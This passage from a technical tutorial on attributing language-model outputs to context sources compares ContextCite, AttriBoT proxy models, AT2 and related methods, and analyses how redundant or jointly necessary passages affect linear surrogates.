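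The paper claims up to 30% fewer queries, which would reduce 256 runs to about 180. The time saved may be smaller, or even negative, because random masks are independent and can all be run in parallel, while Thompson sampling has to wait for each result (or batch of results) before choosing the next mask. Its masks also favour promising sources, so a plain regression on them no longer estimates Banzhaf values, and they aren't a fair test of how well a surrogate predicts random removals. I therefore expect adaptive masks to be most useful for finding the top few sources on a service that runs one query at a time.

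### Predicting the response under any mask

Running more ablations brings a fitted linear surrogate closer to the best linear surrogate, but can't make it more accurate than that. For the library, the typical error would level off at 0.78 logits however many masks we ran. Getting below that requires a surrogate with interaction terms, and with 100 sources there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to choose from.

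SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods that search for the interactions that matter, are correspondingly more expensive. ProxySPEX uses between 2 and 8 times d log₂ d runs, and for 100 sources d log₂ d is 664. The table compares the methods for a context of that size:

| Method | What it estimates | Model runs for 100 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | the effect of each single removal, exactly | 100, plus the full context |
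| ContextCite | the strongest sources | 32 to 256 |
| Paired Permutation SHAP, one order | every Shapley value, exact if interactions stop at pairs | 200 |
| Kernel Banzhaf, at 20 runs per source | every Banzhaf value | 2,000 |
| Regression-adjusted trees, at 40 runs per source | every Shapley or Banzhaf value | 4,000 |
| ProxySPEX | a surrogate with interactions | about 1,300 to 5,300 |
| SPEX | a surrogate with interactions | about 20,000 |

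For a context of this length, ContextCite has a modest advantage over leave-one-out, and at 256 ablations it takes more compute. It saves a lot of compute only when a context has many hundreds of sources and a statement depends on few of them.

### When to stop adding masks

Nobody knows s or the size of the interactions before running the model, so it makes more sense to add masks in stages than to fix the number in advance:

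1. Set aside 32 random masks for testing, and use the same ones at every stage.
2. Fit the surrogate to 32 other masks, drawn in pairs, and record its error on the test masks.
3. Resample the training pairs with replacement, refit the surrogate, and note its top sources. Repeat this a few hundred times, which takes no new model runs.
4. Double the number of training masks and go back to step 2. Stop when the test error has fallen by less than about 5% and the same top sources appear in at least 90% of the refits.

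The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Resampling whole pairs matters because splitting them would lose the cancellation. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct pairs, so at 32 masks the refits will look somewhat less stable than the real fit is.

Suppose the test error is 0.95, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.79 logits after 32, 64, 128 and 256 masks. The last doubling reduced the error by only about 1%, so more masks would barely improve the linear surrogate. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of 1.90, an error of 0.79 may be good enough to rank the sources. For better predictions, adding interaction terms would be more useful than adding masks.

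Sometimes the error settles while two sources keep swapping places. Mayer and Wüthrich show that the error of sampled Kernel SHAP shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with a constant that one can estimate from the sample, and regression on coin-flip masks follows the same rate. If two weights differ by 0.3 logits and the standard error of that difference is 0.4, bringing it down to 0.15 would take about seven times as many masks. Reporting a tie is usually more sensible. (Their numerical check of the standard errors used a game with four players and at least 256 samples, so it doesn't show that such estimates are reliable for 100 sources and 32 masks.)

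The stopping rule can also fail without warning. If five sources matter only when all of them are present, 32 independent masks have a 36% chance of never keeping all five together. The fit then misses the joint effect, and resampling can't reveal it. With 128 masks, the chance falls to about 2%. Running the single removals recommended earlier for testing a surrogate is a safeguard before stopping that takes little compute.

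## Making each ablation cheaper: smaller models, grouping and learned predictors

Nearly all the compute in an ablation goes into reading the context, because the response is usually short. Each mask produces a different text, so the model has to read most of it afresh. Running the n passes in parallel saves time but not compute. The two ways to reduce compute are to run fewer ablations and to use less compute for each one.

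Suppose a context has 100 sentences of 30 tokens each, in ten paragraphs of ten sentences. If each ablation keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, it keeps about 1,500 of the 3,000 tokens, so the model processes about 48,000 context tokens over 32 ablations. Leave-one-out takes 100 passes of 99 sentences each, or 297,000 tokens.

### Four savings for leave-one-out

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines four ways to reduce the second figure. The first is to reuse earlier computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so what it computes for a token doesn't depend on later tokens. If an ablation removes sentence 60, the results for the first 59 sentences are the same as in the full context, so the program can store and reuse them. In theory this halves the work of leave-one-out, though the measured speed-up was about 1.6 times. The scores change only by rounding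 error. Coin-flip masks gain almost nothing from this method because, on average, they keep only one sentence before the first gap.

The second way to reduce computation is to score groups before their members. The method first removes each paragraph in turn and keeps the few whose removal has the largest effect. It then joins these paragraphs into a shortened context and scores their sentences one at a time within it. This assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. For Llama 3.1 70B on Hotpot QA, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97.

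The final scores describe the shortened context, though, and can differ from scores for the full context. Suppose sentences 3 and 4 of the library text were in different paragraphs and only sentence 4's paragraph was kept. Removing sentence 4 would then lower the response score by 0.95 logits, compared with 4.14 in the full context, because sentence 3 is already gone.

The third way to save compute is to run a smaller proxy language model in place of the target model, the one being explained. (The tree surrogates in a later section replace the fitted model instead.) The target writes the response, and the proxy then computes the probability of that response under each ablation. The proxy doesn't need to be able to write the response itself, as long as its probabilities rise and fall with the target's.

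The fourth is to use the proxy only for pruning. The proxy scores every source, and the target then rescores the few highest-scoring ones in a context that contains only those sources.

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a token costs about nine times as much on a 70-billion-parameter model as on an 8-billion one. The table uses this rule to convert everything into tokens read by the 70B model:

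| Method | Forward passes | Tokens read | Equivalent in 70B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 297,000 | 297,000 |
| Leave-one-out with caching | 100 | 148,500 | 148,500 |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 32 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Paragraphs first, two kept, with caching | 31 | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| 8B proxy, then the target on ten sentences, with caching | 112 | 153,150 | 19,000 |
| 8B proxy alone, with caching | 101 | 151,500 | 17,300 |
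| 1B proxy, paragraphs first, with caching | 32 | 22,800 | 330 |

The counts exclude the question and the response. They also exclude the target's pass over the full context, on the assumption that it can be reused from generating the response. The rule omits the attention computation that grows with the square of the input length, so it underestimates the compute needed for very long contexts.

### How faithful the cheap scores are

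Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used Llama 3.1 70B as the target and Llama models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters as proxies. They took about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The sources were sentences in SQuAD 2.0 and Hotpot QA, and paragraphs in QASPER, which asks about scientific papers. For each question, they computed the target's exact leave-one-out scores and used a statistical outlier test to identify the sources with unusually high scores. They then judged each method that used less compute by whether it ranked those sources at the top.

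Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured each method's average precision. At each outlier in the ranking, they calculated the share of sources up to and including that one that were outliers, then averaged these shares. If there are two outliers and a method ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. They plotted the mean over all questions against each method's GPU time.

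On all three datasets, some version of AttriBoT gave the best accuracy available for the time spent, over a range of several orders of magnitude. The fastest versions were more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than writing the response. (The two figures imply that exact leave-one-out takes roughly ten times as long as writing the response.)

Accuracy falls as the proxy shrinks. On Hotpot QA, the 8B model's leave-one-out scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the target's, and the 1B model's 0.88. These figures probably overstate the proxies' accuracy, because most sources score near zero and a few large scores dominate the correlation. Recall of the target's outliers is a more useful measure for pruning. The 8B model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of them, so about one important source in seven was removed before the target could rescore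 it.

Proxies from another model family also worked, but somewhat less well. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tried Mistral 7B and a Qwen model as proxies for Llama, and Mistral and Llama models as proxies for Qwen 2.5 72B. They suggest that proxies match the target better when they share its training data or were trained on its outputs.

### Leave-one-out as the yardstick

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used ContextCite as one of their baselines and report that AttriBoT could match its accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. In their appendix, they describe ContextCite as a way to approximate leave-one-out scores, but its regression on uniform masks estimates Banzhaf values. Trinh and colleagues more accurately describe ContextCite as a sparse surrogate and AttriBoT as a direct approximation of leave-one-out.

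The difference affects the comparison whenever sources interact. In the earlier example g = v₁ + 6v₂v₃v₄v₅, exact Banzhaf values rank source 1 first, although removing any one of the other four from the full context lowers the score six times as much as removing source 1. If the outlier test flags those four, the Banzhaf ranking has an average precision of only 0.68, and more ablations can't raise it. Some of ContextCite's shortfall may therefore come from estimating a different quantity from the one the test measures, though the published results don't show how much. When the response score is nearly additive, the two rankings agree and the comparison is fair.

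Much of the difference in compute comes from the proxy model, which surrogate methods can use too. On a 1B model, 32 ablations of the 100-sentence context take as much compute as processing about 690 tokens on the 70B model, roughly twice the lowest figure in the table. A fairer test would give both methods the same proxy and report both agreement with leave-one-out and accuracy on random masks. Until someone runs that test, AttriBoT is the better choice for finding which single removals matter, but its advantage for predicting the effects of larger removals is unproven.

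### Learning from ablations on other responses

A surrogate fitted to one response can't be reused for another, so every new response needs its own ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this with AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which runs all its ablations in advance on a training set.

AT2 relies on the fact that attention is split among many heads, each with its own weights for how much a token draws on every earlier token. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about field goals. One head put high weight on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others put theirs on apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest, whereas AT2 learns how far to rely on each:

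score of source i = Σₕ θₕ × Aₕ(i)

Here Aₕ(i) is head h's attention to the source's tokens, averaged over the response's tokens, and θₕ is the learned weight for that head. These weights are the same for every context and response, so they only have to be learned once per model.

To learn θ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 coin-flip ablations on each of 2,000 training examples. For any θ, the prediction for an ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources its mask keeps. They adjusted θ to maximize the within-example correlation between these predictions and the measured logits.

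Training AT2 takes 64,000 forward passes. AT2 reduces total computation after about 2,000 responses if the alternative is 32 ablations per response, or after about 250 responses if the alternative is 256 ablations. Once AT2 is trained, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights.

In the tests described earlier, AT2 matched a surrogate fitted to many ablations, both on the LDS and on the drop from removing the top five sources. It did so whether its training examples came from the task tested or from a general collection of instructions. The heads learned with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were sentences.

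These results suggest that AT2 works on moderately unfamiliar inputs. But the tests covered mostly question answering and news summaries, and didn't include program code, contracts or long records of tool use. Different attention heads might be useful on those inputs, and the scores wouldn't show this. A surrogate fitted to one response can be checked for a bad fit using held-out ablations, but AT2 runs no ablations on the new response, so it doesn't provide this check.

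Even on familiar inputs, AT2 can't capture interactions between sources, because it has no terms for them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention contributes to the model's probabilities for all possible next words, not just the one it outputs. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to evidence for both, so AT2 may credit a source that supported "dog" even when the model outputs "cat".

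The scores aren't in logits either, because a correlation doesn't change when all the predictions are doubled. They can rank sources, but they don't measure how far the response score would fall if a source were removed. A few ablations on the new response would be enough to estimate the missing scale and constant, and would also test the predictions.

### When a smaller model is a fair stand-in

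A proxy's scores apply to the target only if the two models depend on the same sources. They are most likely to differ when the target learned the answer in training. Large models memorize more facts than small ones, and Trinh and colleagues found that prior knowledge of a fact lowers the scores of the sources that contain it. In the library example, a small proxy might assign "spring 2022" a high probability only when sentences 3 and 4 are present, while the target would give the date without them. The proxy's scores would then wrongly suggest that the target's answer came from the page.

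The proxy may also be worse at reasoning than the original model. If it can't work out a date from two sentences, it will give the response a low probability under every mask, and the scores will be small or will reflect superficial cues such as shared words.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, propose screening a proxy before relying on it. They fit LIME and Kernel SHAP surrogates with 1,000 ablations per input, which is expensive on a commercial model. By their estimate, explaining 50 inputs on OpenAI's GPT-4o takes 50,000 queries and more than $100. Their screening has two steps:

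1. Once per task, fit surrogates to both the proxy and the target on up to 50 inputs. Accept the proxy only if a statistical test shows, with 99% confidence, that its surrogates predict the target at least 90% as accurately as the target's own.
2. For each new input, check that both models give the same answer. If they don't, run the ablations on the target.

About 99% of the proxies that passed the first step reached the required accuracy. With LIME, the average saving for GPT-4o was about 89% on classifying film reviews but 71% on multiple-choice exam questions, presumably because the models disagreed more often on those. Liu, Yu and colleagues expect small proxies to match large models less well on tasks that need difficult reasoning.

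The second step is weaker than it looks because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. One may get it from reading the context and the other from memory, and comparing only their answers can't tell these cases apart.

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) also suggests that behaving similarly to the original model is a poor guide to whether a model will be a good proxy. The researchers studied agents, which are models that act by calling tools, for example to cancel a flight booking. They asked which earlier step an action relied on, such as the message that supplied a booking number. In one experiment with Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, they measured how often each of several possible proxies would have taken the same action with the same details.

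Attribution quality did not rise steadily with this agreement. Two IBM Granite models agreed with the agent, Qwen3.5-9B, much less than it agreed with itself, yet they ranked the correct source higher than it did when analysing its own actions. The ranking method used gradients and the wording of the auditor's question, but attribution quality did not rise steadily with agreement under leave-one-out either.

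However, "correct" here means matching annotated sources, which a language model proposed and people reviewed. If the standard were the agent's own dependence on each step, no proxy could have beaten the agent. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find the step that justifies an action without behaving like the agent, but not that its scores reveal what caused the action. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues say they are not tracing the agent's internal computation. The annotations are also open to dispute, since at least one reviewer questioned the chosen source in 17.6% of cases.

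The same study ran ContextCite on three proxy models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to explain actions by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model available only as a service. With 64 forward passes per action, ContextCite ranked the annotated source first in 37% to 42% of cases. The new method did so in 38% to 57% of cases with two forward passes and one backward pass, but it also used the auditor's question, which ContextCite did not.

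### Closed models that return no probabilities

The method requires token probabilities for a text the user supplies, so it cannot be used with services that return only text or that give probabilities only for tokens the model has just written. A proxy from an open family avoids this problem, but none of the tests above compared a proxy's probabilities with those of a closed model.

The alternative is to let the closed model write a new answer for each ablation and score how similar it is to the original. For short answers to factual questions, Liu, Yu and colleagues used a small text-comparison model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then used the cosine similarity between the two lists as the response score. This score can be high even when the answers disagree. For example, "spring 2022" and "spring 2020" differ by one digit and may score as nearly identical. For short answers,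 it is safer to record only whether the date, name or number is the same.

Repeating the request gives a rough estimate of the probability. If the model gives the original date in 12 of 20 attempts, the estimate is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.11. With 32 ablations this takes 640 requests, and the surrogate is fitted to estimates that contain sampling noise, which exact probabilities don't have. An effect that moves the probability from 0.80 to 0.78, like that of sentence 5 in the library, would be too small to detect.

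### Checking the proxy against the target

Whichever proxy one uses, a few runs on the target will show whether its scores apply. For the library, suppose a small model gives the falls in the last column, which are invented:

| Sentences removed | Fall in the target's response score | Fall in the proxy's response score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4.14 | 2.6 |
| 3 and 4 | 5.28 | 3.1 |

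This proxy finds the right two sentences, but it ranks them in the wrong order and estimates their effects at about half the true size. It would be good enough for choosing which sentences to rescore with the target, but not for reporting how much each one matters.

A long context needs a check for sources that the proxy missed. Two runs on the target cover most of this, one without the proxy's top five sources and one with only those five. Between them they read each sentence once, so they cost about as much as a single pass over the full context. There are three likely results:

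- The score falls sharply in the first run and stays near its full value in the second. The proxy has found what the target needed.
- The score falls in the second run. The target probably also depends on something the proxy ranked low, although removing so much text can make the remaining sentences harder to understand.
- The score stays high in both runs. As with flat scores, a run with no context at all can help to show whether the target knew the answer already.

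If the scores must predict the effects of other removals, one can add 16 coin-flip masks and compare the target's response scores with the predictions of the surrogate fitted to the proxy. For the 100-sentence context, the target then reads another 24,000 tokens, half as many as fitting a 32-ablation surrogate to the target would require. With a closed model, the first two runs still work if one requests several answers for each shortened context and counts how often the original answer recurs.

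## When passages are redundant or jointly necessary

A linear surrogate has only one weight per source, so it can't describe a source whose effect depends on which other sources are present. This is a problem for redundant sources, any one of which is enough to support the response, such as three reports of the same arrest. It is also a problem for jointly necessary sources, which support the response only when all of them are present. Sentences 3 and 4 of the library text are close to being jointly necessary. Deleting a single source removes the support only when the sources are jointly necessary, but a surrogate fitted to coin-flip masks gives the sources the same weights in both cases.

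### Opposite cases, identical weights

Suppose r sources form a group and nothing else in the context matters. Let the response score be 1 when the group supports the response and 0 when it doesn't. (For a group with a total effect of 5 logits, multiply every score and weight below by 5.) The two cases are

redundant: g(v) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − v_r)

jointly necessary: g(v) = v₁v₂ … v_r

With enough masks, each weight equals the source's average marginal effect. In a redundant group of r sources, adding a source changes the score only if the mask removes the other r − 1, while in a jointly necessary group it does so only if the mask keeps them all. Under coin flips, each of these events has probability 1/2^(r−1), and the score changes by 1 in both, so every source gets a weight of 1/2^(r−1) in either kind of group.

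The quality of the fit is the same too. Write q for 1/2^r, the probability of any one combination of kept and removed sources.

1. Only one combination gives a different score from the rest: all sources missing in the redundant case, all present in the jointly necessary case. The variance of the response score is therefore q(1 − q).
2. Each weight is 2q and each mask column has variance 1/4. The columns are independent, so the surrogate's predictions have variance r × (2q)² × 1/4 = rq².
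3. For the best linear fit, R² is the second variance divided by the first: rq²/(q(1 − q)) = r/(2^r − 1).

This gives an R² of 0.67 for a group of two sources, 0.43 for three and 0.16 for five when no other source affects the output. Adding one unrelated source with an effect of 1 would raise the R² with a group of five to 0.91, because that source produces most of the variation and the surrogate fits its effect exactly.

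For a pair, the two surrogates have weights of 0.5 and differ only in the constant b, which is 0.25 for redundant sources and −0.25 for jointly necessary ones:

| Sources kept | Redundant: true score | Redundant: predicted | Jointly necessary: true score | Jointly necessary: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| one | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

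Both surrogates predict that removing one source from the full context will lower the score by 0.5. The actual drop is 0 if the sources are redundant and 1 if they are jointly necessary.

The LDS, a rank correlation, is a poor way to detect this problem. If masks with equal scores share the same average rank, the LDS for either pair is √0.67, or about 0.82, which most people would call a good result. In a real context, tiny effects from other sentences break the ties among the measured scores and can lower the LDS to about 0.6, but you still can't tell from the lower value whether the passages are redundant or jointly necessary.

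### How LASSO loses repeated evidence

When r sentences are redundant, each one's weight is proportional to 1/2^(r−1), which shrinks quickly as r grows. Suppose eight sentences state the same fact, and removing all eight lowers the response score by 5 logits. Without a penalty, each would get a weight of 5/128, or 0.039. A LASSO penalty of 0.01 sets weights below 0.04 to zero, so the surrogate identifies no sources, even though the answer depends entirely on the context.

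Sampling noise hides the evidence well before the penalty does. The table shows the weights for a group with a total effect of 5 logits, with a rough standard error for a fit to 32 ablations:

| Sources in the group | Weight of each | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

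With four copies, the weight is less than twice its standard error, and in a context of 100 sentences some irrelevant ones will look just as important. With eight copies, there is an 88% chance that none of the 32 masks removes them all, in which case the measured scores don't change. If one mask does remove them all, its score is 5 logits below the others. Each copy then seems to be worth about 0.3 logits, but so does every irrelevant sentence that the same mask removed.

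With the full table, eight sentences that are jointly necessary for the answer also get 0.039 each, even though deleting any one of them would lower the score by 5.

Merging copies before the fit solves the redundant case if someone can find the copies. Merging two of the eight copies leaves seven sources, and the merged one gets a weight of 0.078. Merging all eight leaves a single source with a weight of 5.

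### Copies are not collinear

If a context contains the same sentence twice, LASSO will not necessarily credit one copy and give the other nothing. People who know LASSO from other work may expect this failure because, when two columns of a dataset rise and fall together, LASSO tends to give the weight to one of them more or less arbitrarily and drop the other.

The regression's columns record whether each sentence was kept or removed, not its text. Each copy is kept or removed by its own coin flip, so the two columns are uncorrelated except by chance, even if the sentences are identical. For two copies with a joint effect of 5 logits, the ideal fit gives 2.46 to each after the penalty. With 32 masks, the estimates might be 2.1 and 2.8, but neither is likely to be zero. Redundancy appears in the response scores, as an interaction.

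One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a news story about a betting firm, fits this account. Two of its sentences report in similar words that a director of the firm had been arrested over a £21m fraud, and ContextCite gave them scores of 19.1 and 10.8. LASSO clearly kept both sentences rather than discarding one. The difference between their scores may not be noise, since the sentences aren't identical.

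The copies are truly collinear if the program always removes them together, for instance because it masks every passage with the same web address at once. Their columns are then identical, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. The solution is to treat the copies as one source.

One common version of Kernel SHAP replaces a missing feature with values drawn from other examples, which assumes that the features are independent. Overlapping text violates that assumption. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, leave out the replacement step because retrieved documents often overlap. The methods described here avoid the problem because deleting a document requires no replacement values.

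### The scale decides what counts as an interaction

Whether two sources interact depends on the scale of the response score. The table gives three invented pairs of sources. The interaction is the score with both sources, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither. Zero means the effects are additive, a positive number suggests joint necessity, and a negative number suggests redundancy.

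| Probability with neither, either one, both | Interaction in probability | Interaction in logits | Interaction in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.01, 0.34, 0.67 | 0 | −2.56 | −2.85 |
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.81 | 0.64 | 1.48 | 0 |

In the top row, each source multiplies the odds of the response by 11, as two independent pieces of evidence might, so a linear surrogate fits perfectly on the logit scale. On the probability scale, the sources seem jointly necessary, since either alone adds only 0.09 and together they add 0.54. In the middle row, each source adds 0.33 to the probability, but on the logit scale whichever source is added second contributes much less than the first, so the pair looks partly redundant.

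The bottom row could come from a response with two facts, such as a name and a date, where each source raises the probability of one fact from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of the whole response is the product of the two, so the log-probabilities add exactly. An interaction of 1.48 remains on the logit scale because the full response is likely when both sources are present, and the two scales differ at high probabilities. Scoring the name and the date separately would remove this interaction without any new model runs.

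Using the logit can also make true copies look less redundant than a reader would expect. Suppose one copy of a fact raises the probability of the answer from 0.02 to 0.95, and a second copy raises it to 0.998. The second copy is superfluous for most purposes, but it still adds 3.3 to the logit, compared with 6.8 for the first. A linear surrogate will therefore fit some contexts with repeated facts better than the perfectly redundant case suggests.

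The interaction is worth computing on both scales before acting on it. Someone deciding whether to cut a paragraph probably cares about the interaction in probability, while someone choosing a surrogate needs to know it on the scale used for the fit.

### Telling the cases apart

Two additional runs, one with the full context and one with none of it, help distinguish redundant sources from jointly necessary ones. If the coin-flip masks score close to the full context on average, and the empty context scores much lower, some of the text is redundant. If their average is close to the empty context's score and the full context scores much higher, the answer needs several sources at once. For the eight copies, the average coin-flip score is only 0.02 logits below the full-context score, while the empty-context score is 5 logits below it.

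Plotting measured scores against predicted ones for held-out masks shows how the effects of sources in a small group combine. Two sources whose effects add up produce four clusters along the diagonal, as in the Antarctica example, or three if their weights are equal. For a redundant pair, masks that keep one source lie above the diagonal, and masks that keep both or neither lie below it. For a jointly necessary pair, the pattern is reversed, as it was in the library surrogate's errors for sentences 3 and 4. The plot shows little for large groups, because nearly all the masks have the same score.

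**Remove the top sources singly and together.** For a pair with equal weights and a total effect of 1, removing one source, the other, and then both gives these falls:

- 0, 0 and 1 if the sources are redundant;
- 1, 1 and 1 if they are jointly necessary;
- 0.5, 0.5 and 1 if their effects add up.

The library's drops of 4.33, 4.14 and 5.28 are closest to the jointly necessary pattern. With three copies, the score stays high until the third is removed, so it makes sense to keep removing passages even if the first removal has no effect.

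This test needs a list of candidates, which LASSO can't supply if it has set the weights of all the copies to zero. An alternative is to run the model on each sentence alone, where any one of eight copies would raise the score by the full 5 logits. For the 100-sentence context from the previous section, the 100 runs process 3,000 context tokens in total, as many as one pass over the full text, though each run must also process the question and the response. Single-sentence runs miss jointly necessary sources, and a sentence that begins with "he" may mean little by itself.

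Refitting with a different keep probability can help distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. If masks keep each source with probability p, each source's weight becomes (1 − p)^(r−1) in a redundant group of r sources and p^(r−1) in a jointly necessary one. For pairs at p = 0.9, these weights are 0.1 and 0.9. A source with a purely additive effect has the same weight at every p. In the library example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises sentence 3's weight from 2.7 to 4.0, which again suggests joint necessity.

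Lowering p makes the copies easier to detect. At p = 0.1, each of the eight copies has a weight of 2.4 logits, almost three times its standard error with 32 masks. These ablations also take less compute, since each keeps only about a tenth of the context. High values of p are less practical for redundant sources, because at p = 0.9 there is only about a one-in-four chance that at least one of 32 masks removes both members of a given pair.

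Real groups can combine the two kinds. Suppose the library text had a seventh sentence giving the children's wing's reopening date outright. The answer would then have support from sentence 7 alone, or from sentences 3 and 4 together. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe support in this form for groups of cooperating AI agents: any one of several sets is enough, and each set works only if it is complete. In symbols, with a total effect of 1,

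g = v₇ + v₃v₄ − v₃v₄v₇

The last term prevents double counting when both routes are present. At p = 0.5, sentence 7 has a weight of 0.75 and sentences 3 and 4 have weights of 0.25 each, but removing any single sentence from the full context changes nothing. At p = 0.9, the weights fall to 0.19 and 0.09, so the refit correctly indicates redundancy. It doesn't show that sentences 3 and 4 only work together, but deleting sentence 7 and retesting the other two can. Jiang and colleagues likewise note that identifying alternative sources requires joint interventions.

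### How often facts have copies

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that linear surrogates might fail when many sources contain the same information, but they didn't test this. They plotted randomly chosen examples from news summaries and questions about single Wikipedia articles, with 256 ablations each, and found mostly good linear fits. Such texts do repeat information, but the examples weren't selected for it, so the plots show that additive effects are common but not what happens when a fact appears several times.

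In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens in long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions they tested needed a fact that also appeared outside the location the benchmark marks as correct. In another, which supplies 15 candidate passages and images per question, an unmarked candidate could supply a required fact by itself in 28% of cases. Copies were most common in financial reports (54% of questions) and rare in tutorial slides (4%). Claude, a language model, made the annotations. Two people rechecked 60 questions and found copies in about one in seven of those Claude had labelled copy-free, so the true rates may be higher.

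They then masked the evidence for questions that models had answered correctly. The table gives the share of answers that stayed correct:

| Model | Questions | Marked location masked | All known copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% |

When a fact had no copy, 11% to 33% of answers survived when the researchers masked its only location. The samples are small, but the difference between the last two columns is large for every model. If the researchers had masked only the marked location when a fact had copies, they would have concluded that 76% to 94% of the answers, depending on the model, didn't depend on the document. That conclusion would have been wrong for 41% to 56% of the answers, which survived the first masking but failed once every known copy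 was masked.

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a deletion score can conflate. Removing one location tests whether that location is necessary, and removing every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read, because deleting A, B or both has the same effect whichever copy it used. They also report that an attribution method based on ablations split credit among the copies, as expected from the weights derived above.

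Removing every copy requires finding them all first. Yuan and colleagues found copies automatically, and masking these achieved 78% of the additional effect of masking all the annotated copies. Masking every region that contained a key string from the fact worked at least as well, but it covered three times the area and so removed more unrelated material.

Another option is to change the fact everywhere instead of deleting it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replace a value such as a date throughout the retrieved passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the new value, it relied on the passages, and if it repeats the old one, it relied on memory. The text stays readable, and if every copy is edited, the model can't get the old value from the passages. An early version of the procedure left the passages' titles unedited. This roughly doubled the number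 of answers that seemed to come from memory, because the models could still find the original value in a title.

With the titles corrected, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. Abbas and colleagues checked whether leave-one-out scores for passages could identify those claims. Across six models, the AUROC ranged from 0.541 to 0.667. This is the probability that a random claim of one kind scores above a random claim of the other, so guessing would give 0.5. Redundant passages could explain part of this weak result, since a claim taken from the context can have leave-one-out scores near zero when two passages both state it. Another possible reason is that many of the facts taken from the context were also in the models' memory.

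The same confusion could affect a rule from Trinh and colleagues, who extend leave-one-out to label each part of the context as either the source of the answer or something the model already knew. If no single removal lowers the probability of the response, the rule labels every part as already known. Two perfect copies of the source passage would produce the same result, because removing one leaves the other. Removing both copies before applying the rule would show whether the response depends on them.

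### What multi-hop questions show

Multi-hop questions, which need facts from several places, should produce jointly necessary sources. One Hotpot QA example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues is a question about which artist worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama-3-8B answered that it was Steven Wilson, who released *Grace for Drowning*. ContextCite gave a score of 1.82 to the sentence that names the album as his, 1.79 to the one with its release date, and 1.46 to the one that lists King Crimson among the artists he had worked with.

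The scores identify the right three sentences, but they would look much the same whether the model needed all three at once or each contributed to a different part of the response. Separate contributions are quite possible, since the response names the artist, the band, the album and the year. Removing the sentences one at a time and all together would show which is the case, but the published example doesn't include those runs.

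Linear surrogates in Kang and colleagues' tests on Hotpot QA had average R² values between 0.38 and 0.53, close to the 0.43 for a group of three redundant or jointly necessary passages and somewhat below the 0.67 for a pair. These averages may reflect such groups. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' high LDS on the same dataset is compatible with that explanation, because a jointly necessary pair by itself can produce an LDS of 0.82. Other kinds of interaction could produce the same averages, though, and a low R² can't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity.

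### RISE and the cost of ignoring copies

One response to redundancy is to give credit only for what a source adds to everything else. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score of this kind called RISE, short for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation. For a part of the context Cᵢ and an output T, it starts from

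Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all the other parts)

This is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing Cᵢ reduces uncertainty about the output given the rest of the context. Dividing each Δᵢ by the sum of the Δ values over all parts makes the scores add up to 1.

Sengupta and colleagues explain the idea with directions to a café. Persons A and B both say to turn left, person C says to turn right, and the listener turns left. They argue that a good explanation should credit A and give B almost nothing. But their formula gives both A and B a score of zero, because anyone who knows what one said learns nothing more from the other. A corollary in the same paper confirms this for exact duplicates.

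This is the method's main drawback. It stops repetition from inflating a source's importance by removing the credit altogether, as leave-one-out does. Two passages containing the same false statement would both score zero, even if that statement determined the answer. Dividing by the total makes this harder to notice, because the remaining sources then share all the credit.

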